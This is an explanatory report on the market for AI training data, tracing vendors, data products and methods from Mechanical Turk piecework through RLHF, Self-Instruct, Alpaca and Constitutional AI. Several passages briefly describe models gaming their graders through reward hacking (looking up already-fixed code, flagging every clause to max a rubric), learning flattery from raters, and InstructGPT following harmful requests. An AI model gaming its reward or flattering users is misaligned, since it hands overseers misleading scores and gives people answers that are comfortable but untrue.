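# The market for AI training data: who makes it, who buys it, and the move away from human annotation

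## What AI labs buy when they buy training data

In the market for AI training data, companies that build AI models pay outside firms for material used to teach those models how to behave and work. The main buyers are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The sellers are vendors such as Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Turing, which supply finished data or the labour to make it. Data workers are the people paid to produce, label or check the material, from a student tagging photographs at piece rates to a lawyer writing marking schemes by the hour.

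Firms that once sold mainly human-labelled data now also sell simulated software in which a model practises, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI.

### Where bought data enters training

A developer trains a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, until it is good at predicting the next word fragment, or token. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the text in Claude Opus 5's training corpus comes to more than ten trillion tokens. A pre-trained model can write fluently and has stored a good deal of knowledge, but it is not a dependable assistant. If asked to review a contract, for example, it may continue the contract's text instead.

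Post-training, the second stage, shapes a model's behaviour and skills with chosen examples, feedback and practice. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies have published about six families of models, developers usually start by training the model on instructions paired with good answers. They then use human ratings to help push it towards set objectives, such as being helpful or refusing illegal requests. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, labs have added large amounts of practice on tasks with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and the training reinforces the attempts that score well.

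AI labs use the data they buy mostly in post-training. The web has many contracts but very few graded records of a lawyer working through one, so someone has to make them. This report does not cover text that developers scrape from websites or license from publishers. That text exists before anyone orders it and belongs to a separate trade with its own prices and lawsuits.

### The products, shown on one contract

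Suppose a lab wants its model to review supply contracts. One contract lets a packaging supplier raise prices with ten days' notice and caps the supplier's liability at one month's fees. Both terms are bad for the buyer.

The simplest product is a label, a tag on a piece of data. For example, a data worker reads a contract clause and marks it "limitation of liability". A model trained on enough of these labels learns to sort clauses by type. Labs also buy demonstrations, which are exemplary answers or worked solutions. A lawyer might write the memo a client should receive, and the lab trains the model to imitate it. Developers call this method supervised fine-tuning.

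For a preference comparison, the model writes two memos on the same contract and a data worker picks the better one. The lab uses many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, and then trains the main model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When an AI model makes the choices instead of a person, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

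A comparison records that one memo beat another, but not why. A rubric lists the reasons as weighted criteria, usually written by an expert. For this contract, it might give 5 points for flagging the price clause, 4 for flagging the liability cap and 2 for proposing replacement wording, and subtract 3 for citing a clause that does not exist. A memo that flags both problems, proposes no wording and cites one nonexistent clause scores 5 + 4 − 3 = 6 out of 11. Either a person or another model can apply the rubric.

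Some answers can be graded without judgement. "By what date must the buyer give notice to stop the contract renewing?" has one right answer, and a few lines of code can compare the model's reply with it. This kind of automatic check is called a verifier. In programming, the usual verifier is a unit test, which runs the model's code and checks the result. A prompt and its scoring method together are called a task. Verifiers can grade only part of contract review, because no program can settle whether a negotiating position is wise. For that, the lab has to use rubrics or people.

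A training environment gives the model somewhere to act. For the contract, it could be a copy of a company's document system that contains earlier drafts, a mailbox and the supplier's price list, and resets after each attempt. Barber and Denain define an environment by the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects, and give examples such as clones of Excel, Airbnb and a Bloomberg terminal. A cloned application may have hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one. Some people in the trade use "environment" to mean one software package with one task, and others use it to mean a whole collection.

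A trajectory is a software log of each step a model or person takes during a task, such as opening files, searching and editing. A gold trajectory is one that a human has verified as a success. A lab can use it as a demonstration, which requires only one good run, while reinforcement learning requires several runs with different scores. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier lean towards using gold trajectories as demonstrations because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

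Synthetic data is training data that a model has wholly or partly generated, and any of the other products can be synthetic. A model could draft the memos, the rubrics, or a thousand fictional supply contracts with planted flaws. Anthropic reports that it used synthetic text and images to train Claude Opus 5, some of them from Anthropic models that are not on the market.

### From the lab to the data worker

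A lab usually signs a contract with a vendor instead of dealing with each data worker directly. The vendor recruits people itself, hires a subcontractor, or posts the work on a platform, a website where registered workers pick up tasks. Speed is a large part of what the vendor sells. One founder told Barber and Denain that the established vendors "have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire.

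Anthropic's documents show parts of this chain. The company listed "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the data sources for Claude 4, in a passage that Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* reproduces. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' policy documents, has preserved a passage about the later Claude Opus 4.8 in which Anthropic says its procurement contracts include wellness standards for crowd workers. Such standards reach the workers only if each firm in the chain writes them into its contract with the next and enforces them.

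Legal scholars call this difficulty the "accountability horizon", meaning that a company can see its contractual partners and little beyond them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) discusses the idea in its review of earlier research. In the contract example, the lab may never learn who wrote the rubric, and the lawyer who wrote it may not know which model it was used to train.

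### One order, step by step

Commercial orders for training data rarely become public in full. Chalkidis has reconstructed the usual sequence of steps from early published projects, and two openly documented annotation projects add some detail.

The work starts with a specification, in which the lab decides what the model should learn, what form the data should take, and how much time and money to spend. For the contract order, it would state which kinds of flaw count as serious and how long a memo can be. Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify which objective takes priority when two conflict. If the guidelines ask for memos that are both complete and short without saying which matters more, each lawyer will balance the two differently, and the model will train on a mixture of their choices.

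The vendor then selects annotators and runs a pilot. *PLLuM* (2025), the account of a family of Polish language models, describes a qualification test that the research institute NASK prepared for outside annotators, followed by a compulsory calibration phase. Only people whose answers agreed closely enough with experts' labels went on to live work. A vendor could do the same with contracts by having ten lawyers grade the same twenty memos, comparing their marks with a senior colleague's, and rewriting the guidelines wherever the lawyers disagree. Correcting errors costs the vendor least at this stage, before it has repeated them several thousand times.

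During production, the vendor hands out work in volume, and it can matter who gets which item. The Polish annotators held live conversations of four to ten turns with different models and chose the continuation they preferred. The project reserved controversial, toxic and adversarial prompts for NASK's own people, who had extra training in ethics and safety.

Annotators' work is also reviewed, but the share reviewed falls as volume grows. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project to mark personally identifiable information in text. During the training phase, expert reviewers dealt with 50 to 80 per cent of the annotators' disagreements, depending on the locale. In production they reviewed only 10 to 15 per cent of the data, because review was slow and expensive.

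The seller may deliver the data as a set of files or, for an environment, as a Docker container, which packages software with everything it needs to run. The lab may then filter the batch again to remove items that are too long or break its policies.

Last, the lab tests whether the data helped. The cleanest way is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the new batch and one without, and compare them on contracts that were in neither model's training data. Doing this for every delivery is expensive. If the delivery is a set of tasks, a cheaper check is to run the current model on them and see how often it succeeds. The vendor may learn little about the results. When Barber and Denain asked a founder whether customers used the firm's environments for practice or to generate gold trajectories, the founder thought the question would be "pretty hard to answer".

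### What buyers want, and why they keep quiet about it

Barber and Denain's interviewees put correctness first, by which they mainly meant resistance to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, a coding model may look up a later version of the software that already contains the fix. In the contract example, a model can get full marks by flagging every clause if the rubric rewards every flagged risk and never penalises false alarms. One interviewee's standard was that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". Meeting it takes many rounds of testing, which adds costs that a careless vendor avoids.

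Difficulty matters because common training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task and favour the better ones. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, there is no difference to learn from. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. These standards roughly agree, because a model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has about a 73 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and about a 92 per cent chance in 128. A task the model never solves may be impossible, unless another expert has solved it without seeing the answer. One person suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70 per cent of the time.

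Training data therefore loses value as models improve, because some hard tasks become easy and the lab needs new ones that the model still cannot do. Interviewees thought that heavy users were often the best judges of where current models fail. They also worried about data workers secretly using chatbots to write their submissions. A lab that pays for a lawyer's knowledge and receives a chatbot's memo could have generated the memo itself.

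Labs also want to keep their training priorities secret. A competitor that learned of an order for ten thousand contract reviews could tell what the lab plans to improve next, and could buy the same tasks if the vendor were free to resell them. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Secrecy is also one reason labs build environments in-house. Chalkidis adds that companies treat the finished data as intellectual property that gives them an edge, which discourages them from publishing it.

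### What outsiders can document

Because contracts are confidential, outsiders rely on company statements, interviews and leaks. Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models also have to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content on an official template (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab reported 39 summaries and about 20 models that seemed to lack one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

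A summary can meet the formal requirements and still reveal very little about this market. In its summary, Anthropic confirms that, besides the datasets it licensed from rightsholders, it obtained private datasets from other third parties, which it describes as "covering diverse domains and content types", but it names no supplier. The template is partly responsible, because it has categories for public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and other data, but none for work commissioned from people. Anthropic mentions preference data only in a general description of the corpus.

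Voluntary disclosure has the same gap. Chalkidis found that companies mostly documented the format of preference data well, but disclosed little about how they select and train annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the results. Companies also disclosed less about human feedback in the more recent documents.

Leaks are more specific but far more haphazard. *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, in Tom's Guide, describes a vendor's working document for Claude and mentions an earlier leak at Scale AI. Such a document can show the instructions for one project at one moment, but outsiders can't tell how typical they were. The interviews behind Barber and Denain's account cover more, but most interviewees are anonymous, and the founders among them have an interest in describing strong demand.

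The broadest public record is the dataset that Cen and colleagues released in November 2026. They ran monthly Google searches on 36 model developers, gathered over 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract every relationship between organisations. After filtering, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained. Four of the links connect Scale AI to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, each described in a sentence as Scale preparing or labelling training data for the customer. None of the four sentences includes a price, a quantity or the name of a model. The news stories they come from are about Meta's investment in Scale and a Pentagon contract, and mention the customers in passing.

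The links in the dataset look sound. Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries by hand and fully confirmed 45. One had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four. The bigger weakness is omission, because the searches were in English and used words such as "partnership", "deal" and "acquisition", which are better at finding announcements than purchase orders. About 80 per cent of the links also rest on a single document. Licensed web text is much better documented. The dataset holds 26 documents on OpenAI's relationship with Reddit, including an estimate of around $70 million for the licence and a report that it will expire in 2027.

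The dataset also cannot show how concentrated the vendor market is, because Cen and colleagues count reported relationships rather than money, and their "data" category is broad. In that category, the best-connected tenth of 559 companies accounts for 71 per cent of the relationships, compared with 86 per cent for computing hardware. The most connected companies in the data category are Google, Snowflake, OpenAI, Microsoft and Databricks. Snowflake and Databricks sell software for storing and analysing data, which is a different business from hiring lawyers to mark up contracts.

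## From crowd piecework to paid preference judgements, 2005 to 2023

The trade in training data began with much simpler work than contract review. In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a platform where customers paid a few cents each for small tasks that people did better than computers, such as tagging a photograph. The customer split a job into short forms, set a price per form and chose how many workers should fill in each one. Workers picked the forms they wanted. The customer approved or refused the answers, and Amazon handled the payments.

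Other firms sold the same kind of labour with more management. Lukas Biewald and Chris Van Pelt founded Dolores Labs in San Francisco in 2007, renamed it CrowdFlower and later Figure Eight, and sold answers to simple questions that software could not settle. Customers such as eBay and Etsy could use the answers to improve catalogue search or keep indecent photographs off a site. Samasource, a non-profit that later became the company Sama, brought digital piecework to people in poor countries. In 2009 it worked with CrowdFlower to give small tasks to refugees in Kenya, and volunteers checked the answers through an iPhone app.

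Appen, an Australian company founded in the 1990s, supplied technology companies with speech recordings, transcripts and ratings of search results. Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale AI in 2016, and its early business was labelling images for self-driving cars, for example by drawing a box around every pedestrian in a video frame. In 2017 Scale set up Remotasks, a platform that recruited workers to do this labelling. Many of them were in Southeast Asia and Africa, where competition pushed the pay for some tasks below one cent.

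These firms found and managed people in different ways, but they designed most of their products on the assumption that workers were interchangeable. On Mechanical Turk, a customer saw an account number instead of a name. If one worker left, another could take the next form, and if one was careless, the others would outvote them.

### Testing the crowd against experts

Some good evidence supported the belief. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues took five language tasks that experts had already labelled, posted them on Mechanical Turk, and collected ten independent answers for every item. O'Connor worked at Dolores Labs, which stood to gain from a good result, but the expert labels came from earlier projects and the team published all its data.

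| Task | What workers did | Labels | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in headlines | Rated 100 headlines for six emotions and overall tone | 7,000 | $2.00 | On average, four workers matched one expert |
| Word similarity | Scored 30 pairs of words from 0 to 10 | 300 | $0.20 | Correlation of 0.952 with reference scores, against 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Entailment | Decided whether one sentence followed from another, for 800 pairs | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.7% correct; experts had agreed with each other 91 to 96% of the time |
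| Order of events | Decided which of two events came first, for 462 pairs | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% correct |
| Word sense | Chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% correct |

The whole experiment produced 21,690 labels for $25.82, or about 840 labels per dollar. Workers finished the word-similarity task in under 11 minutes. On the word "president", the crowd and the experts disagreed about only one passage, in which the experts had wrongly marked an Egyptian president as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers labelled it correctly.

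A single worker was usually worse than an expert, and the number of workers needed to match one expert varied by emotion. The average of two workers was as good as one expert for anger, disgust and sadness. Surprise took nine workers, and even ten were not enough for fear.

Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the emotions in new headlines. For five of the seven ratings, a program trained on one set of crowd labels did better on average than one trained on a single expert's labels. They suggested that every expert has personal labelling habits, which a program copies, while a set of crowd labels mixes the habits of several people. The result was useful to anyone selling crowd labels, because it meant customers could do without experts even for training.

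The same data also suggested that workers were not interchangeable. A small number did a large share of the work, and their accuracy varied widely, so some of the most productive workers could introduce many errors if nobody checked them.

### Voting and hidden tests

Customers guarded against wrong answers mainly by paying several workers to answer each question and taking the majority answer. Suppose three workers each independently answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time. With five such workers it would be right about 94 per cent of the time, so each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last.

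The calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If an instruction is misleading, all three workers may misread it the same way and give the customer the same wrong answer.

Voting is also an expensive defence against people who click at random to collect the fee. Vendors therefore mixed in test questions that looked like the rest of the job but had answers the customer already knew. Suppose a worker does 200 yes-or-no items, including 20 tests, and must get 14 of the tests right to stay on the job. Someone who guesses has about a 6 per cent chance of passing, while an honest worker with 80 per cent accuracy has about a 91 per cent chance. Raising the pass mark to 16 stops nearly all the guessers, but it also removes more than a third of these honest workers.

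Known answers can also be used to give more accurate workers a bigger vote. In the simplest version that Snow and colleagues describe, a worker's vote has the weight log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the worker's accuracy on items with expert labels. With natural logarithms, a worker who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, so the first can outvote five of the second. A worker who guesses gets a weight of zero. A fuller version raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the entailment task and 3.4 on the event-ordering task.

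All of these methods work only when a question has a right answer. Suppose a customer asks which of two replies to an email is better, and 60 per cent of people prefer the short one. A majority vote among three workers picks the short reply about 65 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 workers picks it about 98 per cent of the time. Paying for more votes makes the result look more certain, but it hides the 40 per cent who preferred the other reply instead of correcting a mistake. A hidden test would do more harm, because it would remove honest workers for having the less common taste.

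The emotion task already showed signs of this problem. On average, one expert's anger ratings had a correlation of only 0.46 with the combined ratings of the other five. Averaging more people's ratings gives a steadier number but can't establish how angry a headline "really" is. This mattered little while customers mostly wanted workers to outline pedestrians and sort photographs.

### What became of Appen

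Appen invested heavily in crowd work. In March 2019 it bought Figure Eight, one of the best-known businesses for splitting work into small questions and checking the answers, for $300 million. A year later it had moved Figure Eight's products and customers onto its own systems. Within four years, AI developers were competing for people who could write well or judge a long answer. In January 2024 Appen announced that Google, one of its largest customers, was ending its contract.

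Appen survived by changing what it sold. Its main product page in 2026, *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models*, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback by subject experts, coding datasets, records of AI agents at work and training environments. It also lists synthetic data and grading by language models, both of which can replace human labour. Some older products remain, including speech recordings and labelled laser scans for vehicles. Even with three decades in the business and a crowd that covers more than 500 locales, Appen no longer presents simple labels as its main product. The page does not show how well any of its products sell.

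### What chatbots changed

People mostly ask chatbots for things that have no single correct answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent, while classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent. Public training sets leaned towards classification and question answering because a program could score those tasks.

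The mismatch measurably hurt performance. OpenAI trained separate versions of GPT-3 on two public collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. It compared them with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on a much smaller set of newly commissioned human data. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78 per cent of the time, and to the T0 model's 79 per cent of the time.

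InstructGPT was the forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Researchers had used its training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and later to train models that summarised text. OpenAI applied RLHF to almost anything a customer might ask, so the company needed people who could judge a similarly wide range of answers.

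### Choosing forty people

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Candidates marked sensitive texts, such as violent or political ones, and ranked several model answers to the same request. OpenAI compared both sets of judgements with its researchers' own and looked for about 75 per cent agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7; the pass mark was about 6. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech.

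The successful candidates got training, detailed written instructions and a chat room where researchers answered their questions. OpenAI kept the group small so that it could talk to people who did the work full-time. This was very different from handing out forms to anonymous workers, and it made each contractor's taste matter far more. Chalkidis notes that 53 per cent of respondents to a survey of the group were from Southeast Asia, 17 per cent were from the United States, and three-quarters were under 35. Only 19 people replied, so the percentages are rough.

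### RLHF, step by step

OpenAI began by training GPT-3 on the contractors' demonstrations. The training set had 12,725 prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of them, because customers of the original GPT-3 rarely phrased their requests as instructions. The other 1,430 came from customers trying an early version of InstructGPT.

Next, the company collected comparisons. For each of 33,207 training prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to buy comparisons, because four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the prompts could yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. Pairs from the same prompt are less informative than the same number of separate judgements, because they all reflect one person's view of one request. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted, meaning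 it learned the particular examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Keeping each prompt's pairs together solved this.

To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor rank each set of answers instead of taking a majority vote. In a separate check, contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Two people would agree about that often if every comparison had a right answer and each of them picked it about 84 per cent of the time. But careful people with different preferences could also produce the same figure, so a customer can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the disagreements are mistakes.

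### Turning choices into scores

The reward model has to turn these choices into a score for any answer, including answers that no person has seen. It does this with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If answer A has reward a and answer B has reward b, the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

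The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives two memos on a contract rewards of 1.8 and 0.8. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first memo is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 per cent. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 101.8 and 100.8 would also give about 73 per cent.

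In training, the developer shows the reward model a pair and the person's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. It is −log(0.73), or about 0.31, if the person picks the first memo, and about 1.31 if they pick the second. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty, which moves the two scores further apart in the first case and closer together in the second. After many thousands of pairs, the model can score new memos.

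The formula puts every answer on a single scale, which brings back the problem of the two email replies. If 60 per cent of people prefer the short reply, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. That could mean that everyone slightly prefers short replies, or that two groups have strong and opposite preferences. The reward model cannot record which is the case. Training a chatbot to earn high rewards will push it towards short replies for everyone.

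### Training against the reward model

In the last step, OpenAI used 31,144 customer prompts and no new human labels. It trained InstructGPT with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which made high-scoring answers more likely.

To limit reward hacking, OpenAI took something off the reward whenever InstructGPT moved far from the model it had trained on demonstrations:

adjusted reward = reward − β × log(new probability / old probability)

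β sets the strength of the penalty. If β were 0.1, for example, an answer that has become 20 times more likely would lose 0.1 × log(20), or about 0.3, so a reward of 1.8 would fall to 1.5. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pre-training text because RLHF had made the model worse at several standard tests, including translation from French. This reversed most of the decline.

### What the human data achieved

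On requests that OpenAI had kept out of training, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. They even preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's.

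RLHF on the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and in the contractors' judgement it improved the output more than making the model a hundred times bigger. This gave AI developers a strong reason to buy human preference data.

The judges came from the same vendors as the people who had produced the training data, which might have biased the result in InstructGPT's favour. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired another group that had produced none of the data and had not been screened. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original judges did. The team also divided its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72.4 per cent of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6 per cent. The training had evidently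 captured more than the quirks of a few individuals, but the preferences were still those of people hired in the same places for the same job.

The instructions given to contractors also affected how models behaved. For InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, then reversed that order for the final evaluation. InstructGPT followed harmful requests in most cases, and when users asked for biased text it produced more toxic answers than GPT-3. It also hedged too much on simple questions. The researchers thought this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. Later work found that models can similarly learn flattery from raters who like to hear that they are right. A vendor can therefore follow its instructions exactly and still supply data that causes faults in a model.

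### Anthropic and Meta collect more

Two other developers described their preference data in detail over the next year or so. They used different kinds of workers and collected very different amounts of data.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 |
| Sources of labour | Scale AI and Upwork | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Outside vendors |
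| Task | Rank 4 to 9 answers | Pick one of 2 answers, turn by turn | Pick one of 2 answers and say how much better it is |
| Preference data | Rankings for 33,207 training prompts | About 162,000 comparisons | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| Reported agreement | 72.6% between contractors | About 63% between workers and researchers | No single figure |

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, shows how far Mechanical Turk had moved from its original use. Anthropic started with experienced workers in the United States, after spot checks suggested that the general and international pool gave poorer data. About 20 of them produced roughly 80 per cent of the material. The researchers judged these workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, invited the good ones to a shared chat channel, and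 kept working with them. Anthropic also hired people on Upwork, where paying by the hour made it easier to encourage careful work. Mechanical Turk was faster and supplied about 80 per cent of the data.

Workers talked with a model, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the one they wanted to continue with. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. To collect data on harm, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. These conversations therefore drifted towards worse behaviour, and the researchers believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommended that others have workers choose the better reply instead.

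Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It hoped that a large and varied set of opinions would be as useful as a smaller set checked more thoroughly. It did not remove workers who disagreed with its researchers, and the two groups agreed only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The data was still good enough to train a model whose replies workers preferred to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time. But the workers did little fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with broken web links, even though Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful".

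Meta bought between eight and nine times as many comparisons as Anthropic. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on a family of models that Meta let others download, gives a total of 1,418,091. Meta's examples were also longer, averaging about 800 tokens, compared with about 250 in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 150 in its harmlessness data. Measured in tokens, Meta's workers judged around thirty times as much text as Anthropic's.

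Meta asked workers to write a prompt, choose between two answers, and say whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. In training, the company subtracted a margin from the difference between the two answers' rewards before applying the Bradley-Terry formula, with a larger margin when workers had graded the choice as clearer. With a margin of 1, for example, training treats two answers whose rewards differ by 1 as equal, so it keeps widening the gap.

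The grades also show that paid judgements are much less informative when two answers are close in quality. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the worker's choice 80.7 per cent of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7 per cent of the time when the difference was negligible. Meta attributes this to subjective judgement and small details, and adds that people also agree less on close pairs. Buying more comparisons of nearly equal answers is therefore poor value, and as models improve, they tend to produce more of these pairs.

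Meta still had reason to keep buying comparisons, because its reward models were still getting more accurate with each week's delivery when the project ended. Older comparisons also became less useful, because they covered answers from earlier versions of Llama 2. As training changed how the model wrote, the reward model had to score answers unlike those it was trained on, and its accuracy could drop quickly. Meta therefore collected new comparisons every week using the latest versions of the model, which gave vendors repeat orders instead of a single sale. Anthropic had worked on a similar weekly cycle for about five weeks. Meta went through six such rounds for its next generation of models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and had some workers rewrite the better answer after choosing it.

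*Llama 2* reports that data from different platforms and vendors led to markedly different model performance. Meta screened annotators with tests of grammar, reading comprehension, writing and judgement on sensitive topics, although Chalkidis points out that these tests may have applied only to the people who wrote demonstrations. *Llama 2* does not report the vendors' names, the number of workers or where they lived.

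Meta was much more sparing with demonstrations. It set aside millions of examples from existing datasets because too many were poor or repetitive, and got better results from a smaller set that its vendors wrote for it. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. By then, its staff had compared 180 human-written answers with answers from a model trained on such examples, and were surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. Meta shifted more of its annotation effort to paying people to compare answers rather than write them.

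## Models start to replace human labellers, 2022 to 2024

Academic researchers were using models to write demonstrations before Meta's staff noticed how well models did it. Developers soon used models to choose between answers as well.

### Models write the demonstrations

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. In each round they showed GPT-3 eight tasks, six written by humans and two from its own earlier output, and had it write more. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new task. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first, because otherwise its examples mostly had the same answer. For example, when the task was to spot grammatical errors, it mostly wrote correct sentences. A program removed instructions that overlapped heavily with earlier ones, along with duplicates and items of implausible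 length. The method produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found that 92 per cent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 per cent of the answers were acceptable. Training GPT-3 on this material still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Before this training, GPT-3 had mostly failed by rambling and failing to stop at the right point, and examples in the right format can help to correct that even when their answers are wrong.

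In human ratings, the gains from adding more of the same data almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions. Improving the answers helped more. When a newer InstructGPT model rewrote all the answers, the model trained on them did 10 per cent better.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used a stronger model from the start. They gave the same 175 tasks to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model, and got 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500, or about a cent each. Training the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models on them took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the student authors, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89.

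That was a small test, and Alpaca often made things up, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The price is also misleading because it leaves out what OpenAI had already paid people for the demonstrations and comparisons behind text-davinci-003, from which Alpaca benefited indirectly. OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models to develop competitors, which was one reason the Stanford team restricted Alpaca to academic research.

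### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had paid crowd workers to provoke its 2022 assistant and mark the more harmful of two replies. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced those judgements with a model's, guided by 16 written principles. Anthropic had trained the starting model on human feedback solely to be helpful, so it would assist with many harmful requests.

In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify what is harmful in its answer and rewrite it to remove the harm. In the new version, the model describes hacking as an invasion of privacy and advises against it. Anthropic ran four rounds of this on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. It then fine-tuned a fresh pre-trained model on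 the revised answers, mixed with the helpful model's replies to ordinary requests. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

The second stage is RLHF with a model comparing the answers instead of a person. The newly trained model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. A separate feedback model is given the conversation, one of the principles and the two answers, labelled A and B, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each letter. If it assigns 70 per cent to A, the reward model is trained to predict 70 per cent instead of 100. A target of 100 per cent would keep pushing the two answers' rewards further apart.

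When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing between responses, it gave its choice a probability close to 100 per cent in almost every case. Models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent.

People still supplied much of the material:

| Ingredient | Source |
|---|---|
| Principles | 16, written by the researchers |
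| Harmful prompts | 42,496 from people, 140,335 from a model |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 182,831 from a model |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 from people |
| Judgements of the finished models | Crowd workers supplied by Surge |

AI judgements made up about 57 per cent of the comparisons used to train the reward model, including all those about harm. Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human harm labels, and not much less helpful. It also explained its refusals, whereas the earlier assistant had often avoided the question.

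The test favoured the new method, however. Anthropic told the crowd workers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, but the people who produced the older harm labels had no such instruction and rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may have come from better instructions rather than from replacing people. Even so, instructions are much easier to change with a model. When over-trained versions began telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers could rewrite the principles and generate new labels without commissioning more human labels.

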